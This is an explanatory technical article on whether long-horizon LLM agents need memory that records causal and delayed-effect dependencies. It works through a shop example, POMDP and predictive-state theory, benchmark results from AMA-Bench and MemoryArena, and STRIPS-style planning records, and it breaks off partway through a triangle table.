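# Causal and Delayed-Effect Dependencies in the Memory of Long-Horizon LLM Agents

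## What an agent's memory is and what counts as a dependency

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. By itself, it answers one prompt and retains nothing. An LLM agent is a model running in a loop with tools. In each round, the surrounding software sends the model the task and a description of the current situation, the model writes an action, and a tool carries it out and returns the result as text for the next round. The tool may be a web browser, a code editor or a company's ordering system. Some tasks take hundreds of rounds, and an early step can determine what is possible much later. One branch of research on agent memory examines whether a record of what happened is enough to plan such tasks, or whether the agent also needs a record of what depends on what.

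### The loop, the window and the store

Most agents follow the ReAct pattern, which alternates written reasoning with actions. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, describe the usual convention: the software appends every observation, action and piece of reasoning to a growing text, and the model reads the whole text again at each step. The time-ordered record of actions and observations is the agent's log, or trajectory. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, write it as a sequence of pairs,

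$$\tau = \langle (o_1, a_1), \dots, (o_T, a_T) \rangle,$$

where $o_t$ is what the agent observed at step $t$ and $a_t$ is what it did.

A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can accept in one call. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), this limit is the only constraint, since the software can store any amount of text elsewhere. When the log outgrows the window, the agent summarizes it or selects a part of it, and from then on works from the shortened text. Many agents shorten the text well before the window is full, because models tend to use long inputs less accurately than short ones.

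An external memory is a store outside the window that the agent writes to and reads from. Luo and colleagues put the arrangement in a formula:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid \mathcal{I}, o_t, m_t), \qquad m_t = \mathrm{Retrieve}(\mathcal{M}, o_t).$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the entire store and $m_t$ is the handful of entries that the software fetches at step $t$. The model $\pi_\theta$ takes its standing instructions $\mathcal{I}$, the latest observation and those entries, and assigns a probability to each possible action. *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a test of agent memory, adds an operation called Build, which turns the log into stored memory before Retrieve draws on it. Information can be lost at either step, since the agent may never store a fact, or may store it and then fail to fetch it.

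### An environment the agent sees only in part

Memory would matter much less if each observation showed everything. It rarely does, and the standard mathematics for this situation predates LLMs by decades. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, take the case of a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike. They describe such a world with these parts:

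- a set $S$ of states, which the agent never sees directly;
- a set $A$ of actions;
- a transition rule $T(s, a, s')$, the probability that the world moves to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$;
- a set $\Omega$ of possible observations, with a rule $O(s', a, o)$ for the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to $s'$;
- a reward $R(s, a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$.

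Together these make up a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The state $s$ therefore contains everything about the past that still affects the future, but the agent receives only the observation $o$. A robot that reacted only to its latest observation would do the same thing in every corridor that looked the same.

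What it can do instead is carry forward a belief $b(s)$, a probability for each state, and revise it after every step:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s', a, o) \sum_{s} T(s, a, s')\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}.$$

The sum gives the probability that the action took the robot to a given place, taking into account every place it might have been before. The factor $O$ then gives more weight to places that fit what the robot saw, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. Kaelbling and colleagues work through an example with four squares in a row, where the third is the goal and the other three look identical. A move succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise goes the opposite way. The robot starts in one of the three blank squares with equal probability, moves east, and sees no goal. It now assigns probability 0.10 to the first square, 0.45 to the second, and 0.45 to the fourth. After it moves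 east again and sees no goal, the probability of the fourth square rises to 0.736. Both observations looked the same, so the robot could narrow down its position only by combining them with its own earlier actions and a rule for what those actions do.

Zhao and colleagues describe LLM agents in the same terms, with the difference that nobody hands an LLM agent the transition rule.

### A shop with an order on the way

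Suppose an agent runs a small shop. On day 0 it orders 100 units from a supplier, due on day 5. Because of the order, it leases storage from day 5 and books an advert for day 6. Because of the advert, it hires a helper for day 6. It also sets a price, which doesn't depend on any of these decisions. Each morning the agent observes the number of units on the shelf, but the shop's state also includes the order in transit and its arrival date.

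A step, fact or plan depends on another when it holds, works or is possible only because of the other. The shop has four kinds of dependency.

The first is the precondition, which must be true for an action to be possible or to have its intended effect. The advert can run on day 6 with nothing in stock, but it won't lead to any sales, so having goods in stock is a precondition for its intended effect.

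The order has a delayed effect. The agent places it on day 0, and the shelf changes on day 5. In between, the effect is pending, meaning that the agent has placed the order but its effect is not yet visible on the shelf.

If the supplier moves the delivery to day 9, the shop pays for four days of empty storage, the advert announces goods that have not arrived, and the helper comes in to serve customers who leave with nothing. This is a cascade, in which one change causes a second, which causes a third. The helper's booking depends on the supplier only through the advert. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) grades cascades by how many links a change passes through, so the booking would be at depth two. *MEME* (2026), another test of agent memory, uses the term for cases where a change to one fact the user has stated must carry through to other stated facts related to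 it.

The last kind is a fact derived from another fact. For example, the agent's notes may include the line "storage needed from day 5", which the agent inferred from the due date rather than from any event in the world. Unlike a delayed effect, a derived fact does not update by itself when the date moves. If the due date moves to day 9, the goods will arrive then whether or not anyone keeps notes, but the storage line will still read "day 5" until someone works it out again.

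The price serves as a control. Prompting the agent to reconsider its price after the supplier's delay would also be an error, and a memory that linked every step to everything before it would cause this error constantly. The sequence of events doesn't show which earlier step is relevant to the delay, since the agent may well have set the price a minute after placing the order.

Researchers use "dependency" for different relations. Zhao and colleagues define "causal inference" as a skill that includes checking both an action's preconditions and how states depend on one another. Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Dude, Where's My State?*, link one step to another when the second uses the first one's result. That definition suits derived facts but fits the pending delivery badly, because the goods arrive without any later step having to use an earlier result. Doing well on one kind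 of dependency therefore doesn't show that a system can handle the others.

### What a memory may forget

No useful memory keeps everything, so there has to be a test of what it can safely drop. The theory of predictive state representations supplies one. Singh, James and Rudary (2012), in *Predictive State Representations*, start from a history $h$, meaning everything the agent has done and observed so far, and from a "test" $t = a^1 o^1 \cdots a^k o^k$, meaning a possible future: do these actions in this order and observe these results. The prediction $p(t \mid h)$ is the probability of observing those results if the agent takes those actions after that history. Imagine a table with a row for every history and a column for every test. Two histories may be merged, so that the memory no longer tells them apart, only if their rows are identical:

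$$h \sim h' \iff p(t \mid h) = p(t \mid h') \ \text{ for every test } t.$$

*Predictive Holonomy and Minimal Completion of Coarse Dynamics* (2026) proves that this grouping is the coarsest one that still predicts exactly. If a memory merges any more histories, at least one prediction about a course of action will be wrong. Singh and colleagues show that if the table has finite rank $k$, the predictions for $k$ well-chosen tests determine all the others, so there is no need to check all of the table's infinitely many columns.

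Two versions of the shop each have ten units on the shelf on the morning of day 2. In the first, the agent placed its order on day 0, and in the second it never ordered. For simplicity, assume that the supplier delivers on time and no one buys anything. The test is to wait three days and see ten units, then ten, then 110. Its probability is 1 with the order and 0 without it. The rows differ in that column, so a memory must keep the two cases separate even though the shelves look the same. The predictions for waits of one or two days are identical, so a check on day 2 that asked only about tomorrow would not detect a memory that had merged them.

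In chess, too, the legal moves can depend on earlier moves as well as the current position of the pieces. *Causal-fate dynamics of unrealized influence* (Liu, Yang and Lei, 2026) gives the example of two boards with every piece on the same square and the same player to move. Kingside castling may be legal on only one of them, because moving the king or the kingside rook removes the right to castle on that side, even if the piece later returns to its original square.

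*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves that in certain cases an agent cannot get by without exact predictions. Suppose two environments look the same at some point but call for entirely different actions there, with every right action better than every wrong one by at least $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$. Suppose also that any good policy reaches that point within $T$ steps with probability at least $\rho$. If an agent falls short of the best possible result by less than $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho\gamma^{T}\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$ in both environments, where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, then the contents of its memory at that point must differ in distribution between the two. This is because identical memories produce identical choices, and no single choice is right in both environments. The theorem concerns a hidden condition that stays fixed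 for a whole run, such as a supplier who is always slow, but the same argument applies to the pending order, which the agent itself created. With ten units left, the shop should reorder if nothing is coming and hold off if 100 are on the way. If one action would do nearly as well in both cases, the theorem does not require the memory to separate them.

The predictive test is also strict because it covers every possible future, including those with no bearing on the task. Mehrotra and colleagues relax it by counting two histories as equivalent if the *remaining work* requires the same output after either, whatever inputs come next. In their example, six different explorations of a software bug lead to only four distinct answers about which file to edit and what type of date to return, so an agent needs $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits from its past and can discard the rest. By this standard, an agent whose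 shop closes for good on day 4 can forget the order. Chittepu and colleagues relax the test further, requiring only that the same agent succeed about as often with the compact memory as with its full log. These looser tests permit much smaller memories, but they require knowing what lies ahead, and on day 0 the agent usually does not know which of its notes it will need on day 6.

### The claim that memory must hold dependencies

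In their survey, Luo and colleagues conclude from environments like the shop that memory must go beyond documenting interactions and construct causal dependencies across time steps, because real-world causal relationships "involve delayed outcomes and cascading effects". They argue that robust planning follows from a causally consistent internal picture of the world.

The survey makes this argument in one short paragraph and does not test it. It is qualitative and does not compare the performance of memory mechanisms; one stated reason is that no common benchmark covers them all. The works cited for the premise deal with causal reasoning in general, with one on daily activities, one on uncertainty in causality, and one on language models and causal inference. They reasonably support the claim that the world contains delays and cascades, but they do not support the next step, that a memory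 *must* store the links.

The test of what may be forgotten requires a memory to distinguish the two day-2 shops, but it also doesn't specify what form the memory must take. A graph with an arrow from the order to the delivery would pass, and so would a note reading "100 units, day 5".

The obvious objection to storing dependencies separately is that a model could read them from a complete log, which already contains the order, its due date, the advert and the helper. Chittepu and colleagues call the full history "sufficient by construction" because nothing has been discarded.

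Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, accept that an agent with the history has, in principle, everything it needs, because the correct belief about the hidden state is a function of that history. But they argue that an LLM has to recover this belief from raw text on every call, and does so unreliably. The model may act differently on two logs that imply exactly the same state and differ only in wording or in the order of entries.

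A bare log also does not record which of the agent's own decisions depend on others. It lists the advert and the price as two things the agent did after ordering, without showing that the advert depended on the order and the price did not. A capable model can usually infer this, since advertising goods one does not have is pointless, but it has to repeat the inference each time the question comes up.

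This repetition adds up over a long task. If each step adds 500 tokens (word fragments) to the log and the model rereads the whole log every time, it reads 100,000 tokens in the final call of a 200-step task and about ten million over the whole task. Repetition also gives the model more chances to make a mistake. If it works out the pending order correctly 99 times in 100 and its errors are independent, it has about a 13 percent chance of getting through 200 decisions without an error. Real errors are probably not independent, and many would do no harm, so the 13 percent figure is an illustration rather than an estimate.

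The work of rebuilding a missing result can also branch. Mehrotra and colleagues call all the earlier results and computations an agent needs for this the "recovery cone." In their generated tasks, an agent that kept intermediate results needed 13.0 computations on average when each result depended on one other, and 45.3 when the links branched heavily. Without keeping them, the branching case rose to roughly $1.1 \times 10^{10}$. A sensible agent would not work that way, but the gap shows how much the amount of computation depends on saving intermediate results.

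The log is still useful when an agent stores dependencies. Storing them means that the agent works them out when it writes to memory, as *MEME* recommends, instead of at each decision. If it records a wrong link, the error will be there at every later decision, whereas an agent that rereads the log can work out the link afresh each time. Chittepu and colleagues allow only deterministic programs to update their compact memory for much the same reason. Once the original history is gone, a random error at one step could spread through every later state. An agent can keep both the links and the log behind them, but it then has to maintain both, and whether the links are worth that extra work has to be tested.

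## When a log of past steps is not enough

The simplest way to test whether a log is enough is to put the agent's whole log into its prompt and give it no other memory, which researchers call the full-context baseline. If the agent decides well in this setup, storing dependencies can at most make it cheaper to run. If it decides badly, the reason for the failure determines whether stored dependencies can fix it, since they can fix only some failures.

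The length of a task doesn't determine whether it needs stored memory. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on agents for long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) distinguish three properties that the literature tends to confuse. A task has a long horizon if it takes many steps. A model has a long context if it can read a lot of text at once. A whole system has long-term memory if information from one step or session remains available later. Each can occur without the others. The shop's log from day 0 to day 6 would fit easily into a current model's context window, yet the helper's booking on day 6 depends on an order from day 0. An agent renaming ten thousand files needs almost no memory, as long as it can see which files still have their old names.

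### Questions about finished logs

Zhao and colleagues built AMA-Bench to compare memory systems with the full-context baseline. The first part uses 208 logs of agents doing web browsing, software repair, database queries, games, simulated household chores and open-ended research. Annotators wrote twelve questions about each log, 2,496 in all. The logs average 57,506 tokens, but the database logs average about 6,000 and the research logs about 289,000.

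The second part has 1,200 questions on logs from two simulated worlds: TextWorld, a text adventure, and BabyAI, a grid of rooms. It has 240 questions at each of five log lengths, from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Because a program runs these worlds, the true state is available at every step, and the program can use it to generate the correct answers.

The questions test four abilities: recall of what happened and when, causal inference, state updating (how something changed over the log, including things the agent never saw directly), and state abstraction (condensing a stretch of the log to its essentials). In one causal question, an agent had to find the most-starred projects on the code-hosting site GitLab. It typed "most starred" into the search box and got no results, and the annotator asked why. The ordering exists only on the site's Explore page, so the agent had to stay on that page to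 use it. In a sample of 720 questions, 72 percent needed evidence from several separate turns.

Each memory system processed a complete log once and then answered each question independently. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, graded the answers, and its grades matched human grades on 92.7 percent of a sample of 300 answers.

Qwen3-32B answered 52% of the questions about real logs correctly when it read the log directly. It scored lower with each of fifteen existing memory systems, from 12% with Mem1 to 46% with EMem and MemoRAG. It scored above 52% only with AMA-Agent, which Zhao and colleagues designed around a graph of causes.

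The baseline did not always receive the complete log, because Zhao and colleagues limited Qwen3-32B to 32,768 tokens and cut the middle out of anything longer. In four of the six domains, which contain 71 percent of the questions, the average log fits within the limit. The 0.52 therefore mostly reflects questions for which the model had the complete log.

### Why the memory systems scored lower

Many of these systems come from work on conversation. A summary of a chat can safely omit a good deal because people repeat themselves and exchange pleasantries, but much less can be safely omitted from an agent's log. Mem0 uses a language model to extract facts from text and stores only those facts. When Zhao and colleagues gave it a few sentences in which a man called John introduces himself, it extracted four facts, including his job and his dog's name. It extracted none from fifteen turns of a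 household agent's log, with entries such as arriving at "toilet 1" and seeing "soapbottle 2". Mem0 correctly answered 21 percent of the benchmark's questions on real logs.

The same systems do much better on LoCoMo, a test of recall from long conversations, than on AMA-Bench. With Qwen3-32B on both tests, A-Mem scored 61 percent on LoCoMo and 32 percent on AMA-Bench, and GraphRAG scored 65 and 33. Mem0 scored 64 percent on LoCoMo. LoCoMo's conversations average only 9,000 tokens, so some of the drop on AMA-Bench must come from the length of its logs rather than their content.

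Keeping the original text did not guarantee a good score either. BM25, a standard keyword search method, stores every word and returns the passages that best match the words of the question. It scored 0.34. Similarity retrieval fetches the stored entries closest to the query in wording or meaning, usually by converting each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. A plain version scored 0.42. Both methods can miss a relevant entry that doesn't resemble the question. In the shop, a question about why the helper had nothing to do on day 6 resembles the entries about the helper, but may share no words with the supplier's message about the delivery.

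Zhao and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to a failure to capture causal information, but their scores by ability only partly support this. On recall, the whole log scored 0.61 and the best existing memory system 0.48. On causal inference, the whole log scored 0.52 and MemoRAG 0.55. Their presentation slides instead give the whole log 0.564 on causal inference, which would put it ahead of MemoRAG. The paper's figures are more credible because weighting them by the number of questions reproduces the paper's overall average, while weighting the slides' figures does not. In both versions, the memory systems did worse relative to the whole log on recall than on causal inference.

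The baseline's accuracy depended heavily on the model. GPT 5.2 with the log in its prompt scored 0.72 overall and 0.80 on the causal questions, its best result on any of the four abilities. The small Qwen3-8B scored 0.38 on the causal questions. From Qwen3-8B to GPT 5.2, causal accuracy rose by 43 points and recall by 27, so stronger models seem to improve quickly at working out dependencies from a log.

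That is good evidence against storing dependencies by default, though the questions are easier than real decisions. Some are nearly trivial, such as a BabyAI question about whether the agent can drop something, which includes the fact that it is carrying nothing. The logs are also complete, so a delayed effect has usually arrived by the time the question comes. An agent can easily explain the state of the shelf once it knows the goods came on day 5, but on day 2 it has to account for a delivery it has not yet seen.

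### When the log outgrows the window

On the synthetic logs, the full-context baseline's accuracy held up well to 32,000 tokens, then fell markedly as the logs grew to 128,000. AMA-Agent's stayed roughly level over the same range.

The curve starts to fall at the length where the log has to be cut. Qwen3-32B had room for about 28,700 tokens after 4,000 were set aside for the answer. A 64,000-token log therefore lost its middle 55 percent, and a 128,000-token log lost almost 80 percent. The central three fifths of the log contain 89 percent of the needed evidence in BabyAI and 80 percent in TextWorld, so the curve mainly shows what happens when a model never receives the relevant steps. It tells us little about a model such as GPT 5.2, whose 400,000-token window would hold every one of these logs.

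*Harness the Memory* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares eleven ways to store memory, reports a similar drop. With Qwen3-8B, keeping the full history scored 0.59 on LoCoMo, second of ten methods. On dialogues of about 355,000 tokens, where the software had to drop the oldest entries, this approach scored 0.12, while keyword search scored 0.48.

The clearest reason to keep some memory outside the context window is that the log no longer fits in it. This doesn't by itself justify storing dependencies, since keyword search recovered much of the loss without using any causal information.

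### Where the information goes missing

A memory system can fail because it loses information during writing or retrieval, or because the model misuses what it receives. Zhao and colleagues separated these causes with a staged test on BabyAI, where they knew the smallest set of turns containing the answer to each question. They first gave the model those turns in their original wording, then the same turns as the memory system had stored them. Finally, they ran the whole system, which had to find the material itself.

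One example concerns a purple box that drops out of view when the agent moves. In the first stage, the model reads one observation that lists the box and one that doesn't, and has to notice the difference. In the second, it reads a stored summary that already mentions the box's disappearance. In the third, the system must retrieve that summary from among all the others.

| Memory system | Needed turns, original wording | Needed turns, as stored | Whole system |
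|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG2 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Mem1 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| A-Mem | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| MemoryBank | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

MemoryBank, which summarizes the log in blocks, lost 19 points when writing to memory and one in retrieval, so a better search would hardly help it. HippoRAG2, which links entities in a graph to pick passages, lost nine points in writing and 16 in retrieval, so search is the part to fix. Mem1 keeps one running summary and passes all of it to the model, so its last drop cannot be a search error. Later rewriting may have removed the needed details, or the rest of the summary may have made them harder for the model to use.

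The largest loss comes before any memory system is involved. The model got 54 percent of the questions wrong even when it was given exactly the turns it needed. BabyAI questions draw on about eleven turns each on average, and the model may have been too weak to combine that many, or it may have needed to be told how they relate. The staged test cannot distinguish these explanations, but another stage could, by giving the model the needed turns in their original wording plus a statement of which turns depend on which. Any gain would directly measure how much stored dependencies help.

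Zhao and colleagues tested whether memory arrangements that help an agent answer questions also help it complete tasks, using six arrangements in the same Qwen3-32B agent. The agent completed more tasks with the arrangements that led to more correct answers, with correlations of 0.96 in TextWorld and 0.98 on database queries. It completed 47.5 percent of the TextWorld tasks with the whole log, compared with 27.5 to 37.5 percent with four existing memory systems. Even with the whole log, success fell from 85 percent on the easy tasks to 18 percent on the very hard ones.

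Six data points make a weak correlation test, and Huang and colleagues found that one setting, the number of stored entries retrieved at a time, had opposite effects on answering and acting. Retrieving more entries improved answers on LoCoMo but reduced the number of completed tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household where the store held 200 attempts at other tasks. The best system in ALFWorld lost about seven points as the number went from one to five. A probe of Qwen3-8B suggests this happens because retrieved text draws the model's attention away from the current observation and the list of possible actions. The shift in ALFWorld was small, though, and the probe covered only one model. A developer who tuned a memory on questions alone could still choose a setting that makes the agent worse at its tasks.

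### Tasks in which later parts depend on earlier ones

*Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemoryArena, a benchmark in which agents act throughout. It contains 701 tasks, averaging about seven subtasks each, and every subtask is a separate session. When a session ends, its log is removed from the prompt, and only the memory system can bring any of it back. The full-context baseline instead has the logs of all earlier sessions added to the prompt before each new one.

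In the 150 shopping tasks, the agent buys six products in order, and each must be compatible with what it has already bought. Under one task's rules, a compact soundbar works with an articulating wall mount but not with a low-profile one. To pick the mount, the agent must know which soundbar it bought in the previous session. Of the five mounts on offer, two are incompatible, and two are compatible but have a worse price or rating. An agent using keyword search retrieved the rules but not the record of its soundbar purchase, and bought the low-profile mount.

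Each of the 270 travel tasks starts with one person's finished itinerary. Other travelers then join one at a time, and some have preferences that depend on other people's plans. For example, Jasmine wants a breakfast that is rated higher than Rebecca's lunch on day 3 and priced within 10 percent of it. Rebecca's lunch cost $48 and was rated 2.9, so the breakfast must cost between $43.20 and $52.80 and be rated above 2.9. Such references form chains of up to four links.

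In the 221 search tasks, each session adds a condition, and the final answer must satisfy all of them. When building this set, He and colleagues removed any query that an agent could solve in a single interaction. The last 60 tasks come from research papers in mathematics and physics, which experts split into lemmas so that later results draw on earlier ones.

All the agents in the following table used the same small OpenAI model, which He and colleagues call GPT-5-mini in their text and GPT-5.1-mini in their results. The figures are the percentages of whole tasks each agent solved.

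| Memory | What it keeps | Shopping | Travel | Search | Math | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | The whole history, in the prompt | 1 | 0 | 6 | 21 | 50 |
| BM25 | Original text, found by keywords | 0 | 0 | 28 | 18 | 40 |
| Embedding search | Original text, found by meaning | 0 | 0 | 23 | 25 | 50 |
| MemoRAG | Original text plus a compressed overview | 0 | 0 | 22 | 24 | 40 |
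| GraphRAG | A graph of entities and relations | 0 | 0 | 4 | 23 | 60 |
| Letta (MemGPT) | Text that the model moves in and out of its prompt | 0 | 0 | 16 | 11 | 45 |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 0 | 0 | 24 | 18 | 25 |
| Mem0-g | Extracted facts in a graph | 0 | 0 | 15 | 19 | 25 |
| Mirix | A structured store run by several agents | 0 | 0 | 10 | 18 | 35 |
| ReasoningBank | Lessons from earlier attempts | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 | 35 |

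No memory system was best in every domain. External memory clearly helped in search tasks, where the log averages about 122,000 tokens per task. The differences in mathematics were small, and physics had only 20 tasks, so a single task changes the score by five points. The two graph-based systems did no better overall than plain search through the original text. But neither graph records which decisions depend on which, so this result isn't evidence against recording dependencies.

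He and colleagues contrast these scores with what they call "near-saturated performance" on conversational tests such as LoCoMo. They did not test these agents on LoCoMo, and the scores that others measured with open models were well short of perfect. Five systems scored 61 to 76 percent in Zhao and colleagues' tests, and the best score in Huang and colleagues' tests was 72 percent. The near-zero rates also understate how often the agents got individual steps right. In shopping, the full-context agent chose the right product 58 percent of the time. If its choices were independent, it would get all six right in only about 4 percent of tasks. MemoryArena is clearly the harder test, but part of the contrast comes from requiring several correct steps in a row.

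### A complete log that the agent fails to use

The travel tasks are the most direct evidence that a log isn't always enough. He and colleagues grouped travelers' wishes by the number of links connecting them to earlier wishes, and counted only cases where the agent had got the earlier links right. With the full history in its prompt, the agent satisfied 48 percent of the wishes that depended on no one else. The rate fell to 29 percent with one link, 21 with two, 18 with three and 15 with four. Neither missing information nor mistakes inherited from earlier links can explain this decline. But wishes with more links tend to come from later travelers, when the history is longer, so the figures don't separate the effect of more links from that of more text.

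In one such failure, the agent read the full history, which was only about 20,000 characters (a few thousand tokens), and chose a $19 restaurant for Jasmine's breakfast. With Letta, the agent read a note of about 3,000 characters and chose a $45 restaurant with a rating of 3.2. The note was in effect a small dependency record, because it listed Rebecca's lunch, its price and the need to compare Jasmine's breakfast with it. But in a second case, Letta's note omitted details of the first traveler's trip and the agent failed, while the full-context agent succeeded.

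He and colleagues also tested how much a nearly perfect memory would help. They added to the full history the correct outcome of every earlier subtask and a short account of how to reach it. Success rose by about 2 points in shopping, 5 in travel, 5 in search and 16 in mathematics. Even with all the correct earlier answers, this model still failed almost every time in three of the four kinds of task. These results give little reason to expect much more from a better store of facts. The added material did not mark which earlier outcome governed the current choice, so the experiment does not show how explicit dependencies would affect success.

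He and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. No agent completed a whole travel task, so they also counted the share of individual wishes satisfied. With the full history, that share was 52 percent for the small OpenAI model and 89 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The four memory systems they tested with Claude reached between 12 and 47 percent. In search, the order stayed the same, with 6 percent of tasks solved using the full history and 35 percent using MemoRAG. He and colleagues read the rerun as confirming their earlier comparison. It does so for search, but in travel, where the logs are shorter, the stronger model greatly widened the full history's lead.

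Huang and colleagues repeated the travel and mathematics tasks with the much smaller Qwen3-8B. On travel, every method satisfied between 2.6 and 4.0 percent of the wishes. The agent failed at nearly everything, so these results cannot show which type of memory is better or that the choice is unimportant. The researchers also limited the memory inserted into the prompt to 20,000 characters, so even "full context" could include no more than that. In mathematics, the agent solved 9 of 40 tasks with the full history, 8 with a system of linked notes, 6 with the benchmark's own version of BM25, and none with Huang and colleagues' version. These two versions of the same search method differed by more than most of the rival designs did, and a ranking based on 40 tasks is not very reliable.

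### Agents that finish tasks of several hours

Results on long tasks seem to weaken the case for special memory. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR estimated a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, according to episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026). In a report on the capabilities that matter for AI research and development, METR finds that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure and improving rapidly, so newer models will probably manage longer tasks. Even work that takes a skilled person nearly five hours very likely includes early decisions that constrain later ones, and the agents evidently cope with many such constraints.

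The figure does not show how agents cope, because a time horizon measures a model together with the software around it. An agent might reread its entire log, summarize it at intervals, or keep notes that include its reasons for each decision. Coping by rereading the log would suggest that dependency records are unnecessary, whereas notes that include reasons would be a simple form of dependency record. Chen and colleagues list separating the model's contribution from that of the surrounding software among the field's main unsolved measurement problems.

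METR's tasks are also largely software tasks, and a code repository preserves much of its own state. If an agent forgets that one function relies on another, it can search the code or run the tests to find out again. In the shop, an agent can't tell from the shelf that 100 units are on their way. The hours a task takes a human are a poor indicator of whether an agent can recover what it forgets, since the important facts may all be visible in a long task but hidden in a short one.

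Because models are improving quickly, the scores on both benchmarks also go out of date. The newest model whose memory Zhao and colleagues tested was GPT 5.2, and He and colleagues' newest was Claude Sonnet 4.6. The full-context baseline changed a lot between models in both studies, so anyone building an agent now should measure it again with the model they intend to use.

### How to decide for a given task

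A developer can do this in four steps, ideally using real decisions as the test and not just questions about the past.

1. **Run the full-context baseline.** Give the agent its complete log and check decisions that depend on earlier steps. In the shop, one check would be whether the agent reorders on day 2. Another would be which plans it changes when the supplier announces a delay. Include the price, which should stay as it is, to catch an agent that changes everything. If the results are good enough and the cost is acceptable, stop here.

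2. **Lengthen the task.** Add routine days between the order and the delivery while keeping the dependencies the same, and then add links to the chain while keeping the length the same. Record whether the software cuts or summarizes anything along the way. If the agent fails only once text has gone missing, try a larger window or ordinary search before anything more elaborate. If it fails as links are added to a log it can read in full, dependency records become a plausible remedy.

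3. **Locate the loss by stage.** Take the decisions that went wrong and supply only the steps they depend on, first in their original wording, then as the memory stores them, then as the memory retrieves them. Separately, supply the original steps together with a correct, handwritten statement of how they are linked.

4. **Choose the repair that fits.** A drop between the original and the stored form calls for keeping more of the original text, and a drop at retrieval calls for better search. If the handwritten links improve the decisions, store dependencies, bearing in mind that links an agent finds for itself will contain errors and bring a smaller gain. If they make no difference, the model cannot use the information even when someone lays it out correctly, and the remedy is a stronger model or a simpler task.

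## Choosing what each dependency record holds

Once a developer has decided to store dependencies, the next choice is what to write down about each one. "The advert depends on the order" is a dependency record, but a poor one, because it leaves out what the advert needs from the order. Four questions help to compare the possible formats:

- What must hold before this step?
- What did this step achieve, and for which later step?
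- What breaks if this fact fails?
- What would have happened otherwise?

Researchers in automated planning build programs that find sequences of actions to reach a goal. By 1991 they had good formats for everything except the question of what would have happened otherwise.

### Preconditions and effects

STRIPS was a planning program for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, describe each kind of action by its preconditions and two lists of effects. The add list contains the facts that the action makes true, and the delete list contains those that may no longer hold afterwards. In modern notation, an agent can take action $a$ in state $s$ if $\mathrm{pre}(a) \subseteq s$, and the new state is

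$$\mathrm{succ}(s, a) = (s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a).$$

Anything on neither list stays as it was. Cordell Green's earlier system needed an explicit statement for everything an action left unchanged, such as the positions of boxes when the robot moves. The STRIPS convention keeps records short, so the advert's record doesn't have to include the price.

Here is the shop's plan in this form. For simplicity, it combines booking and running the advert into one step, combines hiring the helper and serving customers into another, and leaves out the storage lease.

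| Step | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | money for the goods | order in transit | money for the goods |
| Delivery | order in transit | 100 units in stock; empty crates | order in transit |
| Advert | advert slot free; 100 units in stock | customers in the shop | advert slot free |
| Helper | helper free; 100 units in stock; customers in the shop | sales | helper free; 100 units in stock; customers in the shop |

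The advert's row is its full STRIPS record. An agent can tell from it what must hold before the advert runs, but not where the stock will come from or which later step needs the customers. The same record covers every advert the shop runs, so it can't include details of one plan.

The shop fits the format poorly because classical planners assume that effects are immediate and certain and that only the agent changes the world. The delivery therefore needs its own row, even though the supplier carries it out. Wilkins (1987), in *Using Causal Rules In Planning*, separates rules about how the world works from descriptions of actions, so an action's description does not have to list all its consequences. Those rules could include one that goods in transit arrive on their due date.

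The other difficulty is that the advert can run with nothing in stock. STRIPS has only one kind of precondition, so it doesn't separate what makes an action possible from what makes it worthwhile. *A Probabilistic Model of Action for Least-Commitment Planning with Information Gather* (2013) instead gives an action several possible consequences, each with its own trigger. The advert could then lead to customers finding goods to buy if the shelf is stocked, or leaving with nothing if it is empty.

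Nilsson and Fikes also stored derived facts with the facts they came from. If the robot's software infers from two boxes' positions that they are adjacent, it stores those positions with the conclusion. Before using the conclusion, it checks that both positions are still in its model. In the shop, the agent would store "storage needed from day 5" together with "delivery due on day 5". Truth maintenance systems later developed this arrangement into full justification records.

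### What later steps still need

*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes PLANEX, a program that supervises a robot as it carries out a plan. At every step, PLANEX had to be able to check whether the plan had worked so far, which part remained, and whether the robot could do that part in the current state. For this, it needed to know not only the steps but also which effects of each step mattered and why.

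In a triangle table, each column lists the facts that one step added, and a fact drops out of the column once a later step deletes it. Each row shows the situation just before a step, with an asterisk on every fact that the step needs. The column for the starting situation contains only facts that some step needs.

| | Start | Order | Delivery | Advert | Helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the order | money for the goods* | | | | |
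| Before the delivery | | order in transit* | | | |
| Before the advert | advert slot free* | | 100 units in stock*; empty crates | | |
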